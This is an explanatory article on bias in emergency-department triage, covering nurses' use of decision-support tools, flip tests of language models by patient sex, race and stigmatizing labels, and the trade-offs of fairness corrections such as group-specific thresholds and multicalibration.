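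These effects are enormous for a change in how nurses sort patients, and some of the reported data are hard to believe. All satisfaction scores fell between 8 and 10 for Infermedica, between 7 and 9 for the ESI and between 6 and 8 for the Manchester system, and their spread is almost exactly what would result if a third of the patients in each group had given each score. Real surveys rarely produce such even results. The article reports triage errors as counts out of 6,000 patients per group, although the reviewers read only 300 charts from each. It also describes its allocation as randomized but its design as observational. Boğa excluded patients with unstable vital signs, for whom triage matters most, and gives no results by ethnicity or language.

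Triage software can be tested in randomized trials. 2 Minute Medicine summarizes one by Lin and colleagues, who assigned 43,234 patients to standard care or to software that read their ECGs for signs of a major heart attack. Patients who needed a blocked artery opened got that treatment sooner in the software group. But this software checks for only one condition and reports to a physician. A trial of a general triage tool could randomize whole departments or shifts, so that nurses would not have to use the tool for one patient and ignore it for the next.

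An independent test may come from Kaiser Permanente. Dana Sax, who led the audits of nurses' triage there, also leads the AHRQ project to build a machine-learning tool into the health record. She names equity as one of the project's aims, and her group already has a baseline because it has measured undertriage by race in the same hospitals.

### Advice that only raises a level

At Lawrence Memorial Hospital in Kansas, KATE works out its own level from the patient's record and the nurse's entries. If that level is more urgent than the nurse's, KATE notifies the nurse and gives a reason, the department's director explains in Becker's Hospital Review's *How 1 hospital is reducing bias using AI*. Her example is a patient with a fever who did not mention having had chemotherapy a week before. TriageGO, which Yale's nurses use, recommends a level for every patient, and that level can be less urgent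 than the one the nurse had in mind.

A tool that only raises triage levels never advises a nurse to downgrade a patient she has correctly judged urgent. In the earlier example, a patient's true oxygen saturation is 90% but his oximeter shows 93%, an error more likely in patients with dark skin. If the nurse sees that he can't finish a sentence and wants to put him at level 2, a tool that relies on the 93% might recommend level 3, and a busy nurse might give way. A tool that only raises levels would make no recommendation, and the patient would stay at level 2. Faulty readings and missing histories therefore do less damage under this design, provided that nurses don't take the lack of a recommendation as reassurance.

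When a patient moves up a level, that patient waits less and those already in line wait longer, because the department has no more beds than before. If the tool raises patients from one group more often than equally ill patients from another, the second group waits longer even though nobody lowered their levels. Tools that also lower some patients' levels can make room for those who move up. Levin told Johns Hopkins Medicine that TriageGO helps nurses "confidently identify a larger group of those low risk patients", which fits the Yale figures. The Johns Hopkins hospitals also ended up with fewer patients at level 3 and more at the less urgent levels.

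Hospitals also decide how far a nurse may depart from the advice. Most hospitals using the Johns Hopkins tool let nurses change its recommendation by at most one level, according to Relias Media's *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*. This limit prevents large, unjustified changes to good advice. But if the tool recommends level 4 for a patient who belongs at level 2, a nurse who recognizes the mistake can only move the patient to level 3. Levin and colleagues write that nurses make the final decision and may depart from the recommendation, so the rules may differ between hospitals.

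### Nurses who agree and nurses who don't

Jikguard quotes Taylor and colleagues as finding that nurses at Yale who agreed with the tool at high rates "generally outperformed the AI alone", while those with low agreement rates always did worse than it. Taylor and colleagues don't conclude that all nurses should agree more often, because the nurses who agreed most may have been more skilled and better at telling when the tool was right.

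Some arithmetic supports their caution. When a nurse and the tool choose the same level, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their accuracy must come from the patients on whom they disagree. Suppose the tool is right for 800 of 1,000 patients. If a nurse disagrees with it on 100 of them, and is right on 60 of those while the tool is right on 30, the nurse is right for 830 overall. The high-agreement nurses must have gained their advantage from the advice they rejected, so a rule that made them accept all of it would have made them less accurate.

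The opposite danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when it conflicts with one's own observations. ReachMD reports that a review of AI triage for children lists it among the factors that affect how such tools work in practice. The effect of automation bias on equity depends on the tool's errors. Suppose a tool misses 20 of 100 critically ill patients in Group A and 30 of 100 in Group B, and nurses judging for themselves would catch half of those it misses. Nurses who accept every case the tool flags and judge the rest themselves catch 90 in Group A and 85 in Group B. Nurses who always defer to the tool catch 80 and 70, which widens the gap from 5 patients to 10.

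Whether a nurse's judgment adds anything to a model's may depend on the task. *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (epocrates, 2025) reports that researchers at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York asked triage nurses to predict which patients the hospital would admit. They compared 46,912 of these predictions with those of a model trained on 1.8 million past visits. The nurses identified 64.8% of the patients who were admitted and the model identified 70.8%, and combining their predictions did not help. Admission depends on physicians' habits and a patient's age and history, which a model can learn from records. It is harder to learn from records how a patient looks when about to collapse, which may be why skilled nurses at Yale could improve on the tool there.

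Nurses also work within a hierarchy. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, a survey of the nine Shanghai departments, found that nurses' willingness to use the tool was related to how risky they thought it was and to their psychological safety, which usually means being able to raise doubts or admit a mistake without fear of blame. Nurses who fear blame have a reason to follow the software when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right, depending on which choice they expect to be blamed for.

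### Equal flags, unequal priority

Nurses can create a gap between groups by accepting a tool's advice more often for one group than the other, even when the tool performs equally well for both. Suppose a tool flags 80 of 100 critically ill patients in each of two groups, and nurses accept 90% of the flags in Group A and 75% in Group B. If they prioritize none of the patients the tool missed, they prioritize 72 patients in Group A (0.9 × 80) and 60 in Group B (0.75 × 80). A critically ill patient in Group B is then 12 percentage points less likely to get priority, but an audit of the software alone would find the same 80% sensitivity in both groups.

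The nurses may have been biased in how they took the advice, but the acceptance rates alone can't establish this because they mix two kinds of agreement. Sometimes the nurse had already decided that the patient was urgent and the tool only confirmed it. In other cases the nurse had planned a less urgent level and changed it to match the tool's advice. The table shows two hospitals that would each report acceptance rates of 90% and 75%.

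| Of the 80 flagged patients in each group | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1: nurse thought urgent before seeing the advice | 64 | 40 | 24 |
| Hospital 1: nurse moved up after seeing it | 8 of 16 | 20 of 40 | |
| Hospital 1: prioritized in the end | 72 | 60 | 12 |
| Hospital 2: nurse thought urgent before seeing the advice | 56 | 56 | 0 |
| Hospital 2: nurse moved up after seeing it | 16 of 24 | 4 of 24 | |
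| Hospital 2: prioritized in the end | 72 | 60 | 12 |

At Hospital 1, nurses changed their minds in response to the tool's advice half the time for both groups. They had initially underrated Group B, and the tool halved the gap. At Hospital 2, nurses rated the groups equally before the tool arrived, but then took its advice four times as often for Group A, which created a gap. The final figures are the same at both hospitals, so a hospital that records only the tool's recommendation and the assigned level can't tell whether the tool is reducing a disparity or causing one.

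TriageGO shows its recommendation as part of the nurse's normal work and then asks the nurse to agree or disagree, so its agreement rate does not distinguish nurses who were persuaded from those who would have chosen the same level anyway. A hospital could measure the difference by having nurses enter a provisional level before the software shows its own. This takes a few seconds per patient and may also make nurses less likely to defer automatically, because they have already committed to an answer.

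### Do staff respond differently to different patients?

The best direct evidence on this question comes from hospital wards. The CONCERN Early Warning System predicts which inpatients are deteriorating from patterns in nurses' record-keeping, such as unusually frequent checks, which can show that a nurse is worried. In a trial at four hospitals, researchers randomly assigned groups of patients to care with or without it. *Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Lee, Cato and colleagues, 2025) used the hospitals' computer logs to count how often clinicians opened the screen that explains a patient's score, and found no significant difference by the patient's sex, race, ethnicity or main language.

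Patients whose clinicians had CONCERN also died less often. The adjusted hazard ratio, which compares the death rates in the two arms at any given moment, was 0.644 (interval 0.532 to 0.778), so the death rate was about 36% lower. The reduction was larger for patients whose main language was not English, with a hazard ratio of 0.419. These patients may have more trouble telling staff that they feel worse, so a system based on nurses' concern may help them more. The larger reduction could also be partly chance, since Lee and colleagues compared the effect across several patient characteristics.

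This is stronger evidence than the Yale study because the tool was randomly assigned. But the trial was not designed around these groups, and clinicians who open a screen may not act on what it shows. Clinicians open the CONCERN screen out of interest, whereas triage advice appears for every patient, and the nurse has to accept or reject it within minutes of meeting the patient, when impressions matter most.

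Other hospitals have looked for group differences after introducing an alert. *Equity signals from a deployed early warning model* describes one that warned staff about deteriorating patients on a large general medicine service. The model's sensitivity was similar across groups, but it raised more false alarms among the oldest patients. After the hospital introduced the model, staff recorded far more often whether homeless patients wanted resuscitation if their heart stopped. The article treats this as an improvement for an underserved group. It may be one if staff had neglected that conversation before, but it is a different benefit from faster treatment. The researchers detected no differences between groups in deaths or transfers to intensive care. They compared patients before and after the model's introduction, without randomizing.

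Staff can also respond unequally to patients because they receive different alerts about them. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates by Patient Race* (Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.8 million alerts sent to 512 primary care clinicians in New York, who acted on 14.65% of them. Among alerts of the same kind sent to the same clinician, the patient's race made no significant difference to whether the clinician acted. However, relative to alerts about preventive care, Black patients were less than half as likely as White patients to trigger alerts about medication and about 30% more likely to trigger alerts about chronic disease.

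Comparing how each clinician responds to alerts for different patient groups misses gaps that arise because the groups see different clinicians. If one group's patients mostly see clinicians who act on 10% of alerts, and another group's mostly see clinicians who act on 20%, the first group gets half as much benefit from the same software, but this comparison will show no gap. The same could happen at triage if nurses who distrust the tool tend to work at the hospitals, or on the night shifts, where one group's patients more often arrive.

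## Language models that read triage notes

TriageGO, the tool that Yale's nurses use, works from vital signs, a complaint and a list of diagnoses. A language model can also read the nurse's note, which can include the nurse's impressions of the patient and details that forms leave out, such as how a pain began or when the patient last used heroin. Researchers have tested whether such models treat two patients alike when only the description of the person differs. The results vary widely between models, and several are the opposite of the patterns in human triage.

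### How a language model assigns a level

The simplest method is a written instruction, or prompt. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, told OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to act as a triage nurse with over 20 years' experience. The prompt summarized the five ESI levels, gave the patient's age, sex, race, complaint, vital signs and pain score, and asked for a level with a short justification. Prompting involves no training on hospital records, so nobody chooses a training target. Any assumptions the model makes about women, poor people or frequent visitors come from the general text its developers trained it on.

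Developers can also include past patients in the prompt. *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,000 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess. With a plain prompt, the model matched the nurse's level 56.8% of the time, about the same as a simple statistical model (56.4%). When the prompt included 40 similar past patients and the levels nurses had given them, the match rose to 67.8%. But this has the same problem as training on nurses' scores, because the model also moves closer to the nurses where they were wrong.

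With the plain prompt, the model was right on 78.7% of teaching cases from the ESI handbook. These cases are tidier than real ones, and the model may have been trained on them because the handbook is public.

### Laboratory tests and tools in use

Researchers have mostly tested these models on old records. *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults*, an early example from 2024, asked a model which of two past patients was sicker. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested several models on 39,375 past patients at one university hospital. *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) also used real triage records, and states that evidence from real clinical environments remains limited.

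Hospitals use language models mainly for work other than triage. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant built into the records system of a European university hospital, where 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations with it in five months. In the pilot, more than 70% of the conversations were about summarizing records, finding information or drafting notes. A summary can still affect a patient's priority if it repeats a label from an old note to the next clinician.

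Some software already gives advice on urgency outside the emergency department. Hughes (2026) reports in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that the institute is extending an AI voice agent to the phone lines of all eight of its North Carolina sites. In a pilot, the agent cut the share of calls that went straight to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds.

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, advises the public directly on how soon to seek care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test with 60 cases written by clinicians, each presented under 16 conditions. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. Patients who follow such advice may never reach a triage nurse, so audits of emergency triage would miss them.

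Neither of these tools assigns triage levels at an emergency department's front desk. Emergency rooms are starting to test chatbots for that purpose, according to *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026). The flip tests so far have all used past records, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

### Building a flip test

In one flip test, Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, changed the patient's sex. They built it as follows.

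1. Take a real visit. One was a 59-year-old woman at Beth Israel with abdominal pain, who was breathing 46 times a minute and rated her pain at 8 out of 10.
2. Add a first name. The hospital had removed names from the records, so the researchers drew one from government name lists, to suit the patient's sex and race. They called this patient Keisha.
3. Write a twin that differs only in the detail under test. The twin was DeShawn, a 59-year-old man with the same complaint, vital signs and medications.
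4. Send the two versions to the model separately and ask for an ESI level each time.
5. Count the pairs that got different levels, which gives the flip rate. Then count how often the woman got the less urgent level and how often the man did.

Young and Matthews did this for 9,346 pairs and five models, leaving out complaints such as pregnancy, where changing the sex would make no sense. The table's two middle columns are calculated from the flip rates and ratios they report. The last column gives the results after they removed the name, age and sex from both versions.

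| Model | Pairs with different levels | Woman less urgent | Man less urgent | Different levels, details removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super (NVIDIA) | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 11.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano (OpenAI) | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.8% |

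With those details removed, the two versions of a case should contain the same words, so a consistent model would give them the same level. DeepSeek gave different levels to 11.9% of these pairs, almost exactly the rate when the sexes differed, so its flips between men and women show little except that the model is unstable. Nemotron changed its answer more often when the texts matched than when the sexes differed.

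Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to sex, because every flip rate exceeded 5%. To estimate how often a model changes its answer to an identical case, they gave Gemini the same 499 cases twice and found a rate of 0.4%. They did not test the other models this way, and the last column suggests that the rate is far higher for some of them. That column may overstate the rate a little, since a case without an age is vaguer and so easier to judge either way.

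The direction of the changes is better evidence of bias than their number, because random instability should lower women's and men's urgency ratings equally often. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man (interval 1.90 to 2.44), and the ratio fell to 1.00 when the details were removed. Gemini's ratio was 1.34. The split was close to even for GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral, and Nemotron slightly favored women.

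### Women, men and chest pain

The models that favored men resemble human triage. In the Bordeaux study, whose model imitated nurses, Guerra-Adames and colleagues found a gap of 2.2 percentage points against women in US records. The gap is 4.4 points for DeepSeek (8.2 minus 3.8) and 1.7 for Gemini. Young and Matthews call their effects much larger than those in the Bordeaux study, but they compare a ratio with a difference in percentage points. On the same scale, only DeepSeek's gap is clearly larger, and Young and Matthews's sample had far more extreme cases than a normal day in an emergency department.

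DeepSeek's gap was widest for chest pain, where the woman got the less urgent level in 91 pairs and the man in 10. Gemini's ratio for chest pain was 4.83. Human staff show the same pattern in Peitzman's hospital and in the French experiment with pictures of patients.

The models differed from the human record on age. Among patients under 45, Gemini rated men less urgent slightly more often than women, but for patients over 64 it rated women less urgent 2.13 times as often as men. Young and Matthews point out that among real heart-attack patients, younger women fare worst compared with men.

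Instructing the models to ignore demographics lowered Gemini's ratio to 1.10 but left DeepSeek's at 2.12, and roughly tripled or quadrupled the flip rates of Mistral and GPT-4.1 Nano. Asking the models to reason step by step made all five agree less with nurses and raised the flip rates of four, to between 46.9% and 63.9%.

### Sex and race together

Lee and colleagues also ran a flip test on a small public sample of the Beth Israel records. They wrote each case in 12 versions, combining two sexes with six racial groups, and gave them to seven models. A journal has since published a version of the study as *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*. The table shows the average ESI levels that five of the models gave with a plain prompt. Lower numbers are more urgent.

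| Model | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.05 | 2.75 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| GPT-4o | 3.05 | 3.11 | 2.93 | 3.02 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.78 | 2.73 | 2.57 | 2.33 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.10 | 3.00 | 2.71 | 2.52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.52 | 2.51 | 2.47 | 2.48 |

Five of the seven models rated Black patients as more urgent than White patients with identical records, by a statistically significant margin. The other two, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini, showed no significant difference by race. Three of the seven rated women as significantly more urgent than men, and none rated women as significantly less urgent. Human triage usually shows the opposite pattern for both race and sex.

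Analyzing sex and race together shows gaps that looking at either alone would hide. GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38, two-thirds of a level more urgent than its average for White men. The model's average differed by 0.3 levels between White men and White women, but did not differ by sex among Black patients.

These averages rest on few cases. Every figure for Claude 3 Sonnet matches a whole number divided by 42, and every figure for GPT-4o matches a whole number divided by 44, so the comparisons for those models probably used 42 and 44 patients. Each patient appears in all 12 versions, which makes the comparison more precise than one between separate groups of that size, but a different few dozen patients might still give different gaps.

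### Details that stand in for the person

If a hospital responds by removing race and sex from the note, the rest of the text can still carry much of the same information. Zhang therefore tested details that are not supposed to affect the triage level. He wrote 32 of them in a favorable and an unfavorable form, such as having private insurance or none, and added them one at a time to 220 Beth Israel records. For about three-quarters of the details, GPT-4o-mini gave significantly different average levels to the two forms. Some details moved the level in the same direction in both forms, so merely mentioning the topic seems to have been enough to change it.

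GPT-4o-mini treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity. In the Beth Israel records, White patients were more likely than Black patients with the same triage level to arrive by ambulance. The model would therefore tend to rate White patients as more urgent even if it never saw their race. In Lee and colleagues' test of the same model, the racial label had the opposite effect, so a hospital that deleted race from its notes could reverse the direction of the bias.

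However, some of the 32 details are relevant to urgency. For example, a good nurse might act on the unfavorable forms in which the patient left the hospital within the past two weeks or is afraid of a partner.

The most informative study of such details comes from UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas, where Philip Jarrett and colleagues compared the models' choices with what later happened to real patients. *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how the researchers used records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel to pair patients who looked equally ill on arrival, although only one of them later got worse. Three open-source models had to choose which patient to prioritize. With neutral clinical information, all three picked the patient who later got worse well over half the time.

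The researchers then added a single detail to the record of the patient who later got worse. They ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail, according to Alexander. Calling the patient a heavy user of the emergency department moved priority away from them in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and this happened with every model and in both hospitals' data. A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Adding the patient's race, language or insurance had no consistent harmful effect.

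Wording also mattered, with stigmatizing phrases doing more damage than neutral ones in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But some of the phrases differ in facts as well as tone. UT Southwestern gives the example of "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". Someone who injected heroin that day has a higher risk of overdose and serious infection than someone in stable treatment, so a careful nurse would worry more about that patient. If the second phrase lowered a patient's priority, that error is worse than a reaction to tone alone.

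Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also report in *Artificial Intolerance* that stigmatizing language in clinical notes skews the decisions of language models, and that clinicians often use such language unintentionally. This language can pass one clinician's low opinion of a patient on to a tool that a different nurse consults years later.

A label could also create a gap between groups, though probably a small one. Suppose staff have labeled 20% of the seriously ill patients in Group A as frequent visitors, and 10% in Group B. If the label makes 9% of labeled patients lose their priority, that affects 1.8 of every hundred seriously ill patients in Group A and 0.9 in Group B. Changing the patient's race in the note would not reveal the cause, because the model responds to the label.

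### Teams of models

Some developers now have several copies of a model discuss a case, in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested whether bias cancels out too, using 120 Beth Israel cases and five models (versions of Qwen, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi and Llama). Five copies of the same model each assigned a level, then revised it over two rounds after reading other copies' answers, and a final step combined the five answers into one decision. The study compared four arrangements, in which each copy could read all the others, its two neighbors, only the copy before it in a chain, or the others through a central copy.

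Before any discussion, switching the patient's race from White to Black changed the triage level in 6.2% to 10.6% of cases, depending on the model. Most changes gave the Black version a more urgent level. With Llama, the Black version was more urgent in 99 cases and less urgent in 11. Phi's changes were the most even, with 63 more urgent and 26 less urgent.

Discussion did not remove the gap. In all 20 combinations of model and arrangement, the team rated the Black version as more urgent on average, by 0.02 to 0.07 of a level, which is equivalent to a difference of one level for two to seven patients in every hundred. For every model, at least one arrangement left the gap unchanged or widened it, but that arrangement differed from model to model.

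In one case, three of the five copies rated the Black version one level more urgent than the White version, and the other two rated both versions the same. After one round of discussion, those two switched to the majority's answer. A team of copies can outvote a member that makes an unusual mistake, but here most members shared the bias, so the vote removed the equal ratings.

The usual checks would not have caught this. Measured against the recorded triage levels, the models' error differed by no more than 0.034 of a level between the two versions. In four of the five models, the error was slightly smaller for the Black version, because the models tended to rate everyone as less urgent than the nurses had. When Wang and colleagues had two of the models explain their decisions, the two versions got different levels in 62 of 720 paired runs. None of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions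 mentioned race.

Deleting every mention of race before the final step changed the gap by no more than about 0.02, since the copies' earlier levels already reflected race. Telling each copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Deleting race at the start makes the versions identical, so no gap is possible in this test, and it reduced accuracy only slightly. Deleting race from a real note would still leave mentions of ambulances, insurance and labels.

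The team's gap is about as large as the human gap that Joseph and colleagues found in chest pain, where nurses rated Black patients an average of 0.07 levels less urgent. The two gaps could offset each other on average without correcting the nurses' errors. Suppose nurses underrate seven Black patients in every hundred by one level, and a model raises five other Black patients by one level. The average gap falls from 0.07 to 0.02, but the seven patients whom nurses underrated still wait too long. Wang and colleagues add that rating patients as too urgent takes staff and beds from others and exposes people to unnecessary tests.

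### What a changed answer proves

When a model changes its answer, the cause may be instability, prejudice or a real difference in risk. Researchers can measure instability by giving the model each version of a note several times, then compare it with the size of any gap that remains between versions.

It is harder to tell whether a gap reflects risk or prejudice. As in the French experiment, some gap between men and women with chest pain could be correct, because middle-aged men have more heart attacks. But women's risk catches up with men's as they age, so a gap based on real risk should narrow in older patients, and Gemini's widened. This makes prejudice a more likely explanation for Gemini's gap, although its figures by age cover all complaints, not just chest pain.

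Race can also be relevant to urgency, even among patients with identical records. Pulse oximeters miss more low oxygen in patients with dark skin, so a model could be right to rate the Black version of a patient with a reading of 93% as more urgent. Wang and colleagues could test this by checking whether the gap they found is concentrated among patients with readings just above the ESI's limit of 92%. If the gap is just as large for patients with a sprained ankle, oximeter error does not explain it.

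The Dallas study can show that a model chose wrongly, because the researchers know which patient in each pair got worse. But they added the details only to that patient, so any detail that lowers priority will look harmful. If frequent visitors get worse less often than other patients with the same vital signs, a model that ranked them lower would be right more often than wrong, but this test would count only its mistakes. Adding the same detail to the other patient in each pair would show how often the detail improves the choice.

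A flip test of an off-the-shelf model provides no evidence about any hospital's staff. Guerra-Adames and colleagues tested a model that imitates nurses, but even they caution that conclusions about bedside care would first require clinicians to triage the patients again without knowing their sex, or a check against charts or outcomes. The cases also leave out much of what a nurse sees. Young and Matthews note that they lack the patient's appearance, effort of breathing and ability to walk.

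An unchanged answer is not necessarily right. When Young and Matthews asked Gemini to reason step by step, its ratio of changes against women to changes against men became 1.00, meaning the two were balanced. But it had put 93% of patients at level 1, the level for people who need lifesaving treatment immediately.

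## Correcting a biased tool

Suppose a hospital finds that its triage tool misses more ill patients in one group than in another. The hospital can lower the threshold for that group, retrain the model under a fairness constraint, tune it to local patients, or add or remove race as an input. Each option changes who gets flagged, and therefore who waits. The hospital also has to choose which measure to equalize, because it usually can't equalize them all.

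### Why every measure cannot be equal

The false-positive rate is the share of well patients whom a tool flags. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that it is tied to three other quantities:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

Here p is the illness rate and PPV is the positive predictive value. The formula follows from counting patients. Suppose 10% of 1,000 patients are ill, and a tool has a sensitivity of 60% and a PPV of 25%. The tool flags 60 of the 100 ill patients. Those 60 are a quarter of all its flags, so it also flags 180 of the 900 well patients, a false-positive rate of 20%. If only 5% of another group are ill, the same sensitivity and PPV give a false-positive rate of about 9.5%. The hospital can raise that rate to 20% to match the first group, but then the PPV falls.

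| Per 1,000 patients | Group A, 10% ill | Group B, 5% ill, same PPV as A | Group B, 5% ill, same false-positive rate as A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 60 of 100 | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Well patients flagged | 180 of 900 | 90 of 950 | 190 of 950 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 9.5% | 20% |
| PPV | 25% | 25% | 14% |

The conflict disappears only if the groups are equally ill or the tool never raises a false alarm. The formula also fits real alerts. For Epic's sepsis model at Emory, where 3.5% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis, the formula predicts a false-positive rate of 6.5%, and Wong and colleagues measured about 6%.

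Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that predicts which criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high-risk. She showed that some gap of this kind was unavoidable, because COMPAS had equal PPVs for both groups while 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the White defendants reoffended. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) reaches a similar result for the scores themselves. A false alarm can lengthen a sentence in court, but at triage it moves a patient up the queue, so lower sensitivity usually harms a group of patients more than a higher rate of false alarms.

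*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers a partial solution by separating the score from the decision. A hospital could show nurses a risk percentage calibrated for every group and set the alert cut-offs so that error rates are equal across groups. But the PPVs would still differ, as in the last column of the table, and nurses might learn to take alerts about Group B less seriously.

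The formula uses the recorded illness rate. If Group B's true rate were also 10% and clinicians had missed half the cases, the hospital's own testing would have caused the conflict between measures.

### A lower threshold for one group

In the earlier example of an audit that found no gap, an alert caught 56 of 100 patients with sepsis in Group A and 48 of 100 in Group B. The hospital can make these rates equal by lowering Group B's threshold until the alert catches 56 there too. Suppose the alert flags 90 well patients in Group B at the old threshold and 150 at the new one. It then catches eight more cases and raises 60 more false alarms, or 7.5 for each extra case.

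Some of that burden falls on the patients with false alarms, who may get blood tests or antibiotics they don't need. In a crowded department, much of the rest falls on people in the waiting room. If staff see flagged patients first, 68 more people go ahead of the unflagged patients in both groups, including the 44 septic patients in each group whom the alert still misses. If Group B makes up most of the hospital's patients, its members also bear most of the delay.

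The gain also depends on whether nurses keep responding to alerts. The share of Group B's alerts that are correct falls from 35% to 27%. If nurses acted on 90% of the alerts before the change and 77% afterwards, they would treat 43 septic patients either way.

The hospital could keep the total number of flags constant by raising Group A's threshold at the same time. Whether this finds more cases overall depends on how many of the patients near each cut-off are septic. Of the 68 newly flagged patients in Group B, 8 are septic, or about 12%. If 12% of the 68 Group A patients who lose their flags are also septic, the hospital finds the same number of cases and the gap between the groups reverses. If only 5% are septic, the hospital loses three or four cases and gains eight, which means the single threshold was flagging too few Group B patients. If 20% are septic, it loses about 14 and gains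 eight.

Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, make a similar argument against equalizing error rates for its own sake. In their example of lung cancer screening, a risk model with the common 2% risk threshold misses 44% of Hispanic people who have lung cancer, 28% of Asian people, 13% of White people and 10% of Black people. Missing about 15% in every group would require thresholds of 1.1%, 1.3%, 2.1% and 2.3%, respectively. Hospitals would then scan Hispanic and Asian people whose risk is too low for a scan to be worth its harms, and skip some Black people who would benefit.

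That argument assumes that a given score means the same risk in every group. Suppose the records contain 90% of Group A's sepsis cases and 70% of Group B's, with the missing cases spread evenly within each group, and that the model's inputs distinguish the groups. A patient with a true risk of 10% then scores 9% in Group A and 7% in Group B, so a lower threshold for Group B would treat equally ill patients alike. Since a hospital can't see its unrecorded cases, it needs separate evidence, such as estimates of illness in untested patients, to tell whether its scores mean the same risk in every group.

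Group thresholds are easy to adopt because they leave the model unchanged, which makes them attractive to a hospital that bought its tool from a vendor. In *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net*, Mackin, Major and colleagues (2025) tested them at New York City's public hospital system on two models, one predicting urgent visits for asthma and the other unplanned readmissions. To succeed, a method had to bring gaps in the share of cases missed below five percentage points, reduce accuracy by less than 10%, and change the number of alerts by less than 20%. Thresholds by race for the asthma model and by insurance for the readmission model met all three conditions. A method that reclassified patients with scores near the threshold according to their group did not. The conditions don't measure whether any patient got better care, and a 20% rise in urgent flags would matter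 more in a full emergency department than in an asthma program.

Separate thresholds are unreliable for small groups. In *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction*, they made predictions worse for patients under 30, probably because the researchers had too few of them to set a threshold that held up on new data. Of the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study, Emory had 1,074 Black patients with sepsis, enough to measure an alert's sensitivity in that group to within about three percentage points. Oregon Health & Science had 53, which gives a margin of about 13 points. Oregon can't simply use Emory's threshold, because the score that catches 60% of cases differs so much between hospitals.

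If the threshold depends on race, the tool needs each patient's race as an input at the front desk, and the law may limit using race this way.

### Retraining under a constraint

Developers can instead build fairness into the model. Many methods check race and sex separately, so a model can be fair to women on average and to Asian patients on average, but not to Asian women. Lett and colleagues tested whether defining groups by both traits at once helps, using models that predict hospital admission. Their data covered adult visits to Beth Israel Deaconess and 22,222 visits to Boston Children's Hospital. They repeated each experiment 100 times, training on a different random half of the data each time.

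They used two methods with different aims.

1. Multicalibration corrects a finished model. It looks for groups in which predicted and actual admission rates differ, adjusts the predictions, and repeats until no group is off by more than one percentage point. To avoid chasing noise, it ignores groups smaller than 0.1% of the sample.
2. Fairness-oriented multiobjective optimization (FOMO) works during training. It looks for models that are accurate overall and also miss as few admissions as possible in the group where they miss the most.

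FOMO is designed to help the worst-served group rather than equalize error rates, because a developer can equalize them by making the model worse for everyone else. It also counts overall accuracy so that the model can't reduce its misses by flagging nearly everyone. Lett and colleagues want to prevent this because false alarms cause crowding for waiting patients.

The table shows averages over the combined groups, such as Black women or Asian men. Calibration error is the typical difference between predicted and actual admission rates, in percentage points.

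| | No correction | Race and sex separately | Race and sex combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults: calibration error | 8.3 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Children: calibration error | 11.1 | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| Adults: admitted patients missed | 14.2% | 13.2% | 12.5% |

Among the children, correcting for combined groups cut the share of missed admissions from 10.8% to 10.2%. Overall accuracy hardly changed; AUROCs stayed within 0.01 of the uncorrected models'. The only visible decline was in the children's data, where average precision (roughly, how often flags are correct across all thresholds) fell from 0.67 to 0.64, mostly at thresholds so high that the model flagged few patients.

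The correction had little downside here, but it improved fairness only modestly. The adult model missed 17 fewer of every 1,000 admitted patients. It still missed 20.6% of admitted Native American men, compared with 21.8% when it treated race and sex separately. The interval for that group is wide, from 14% to 27%, because Native American patients of both sexes made only 427 visits in nine years.

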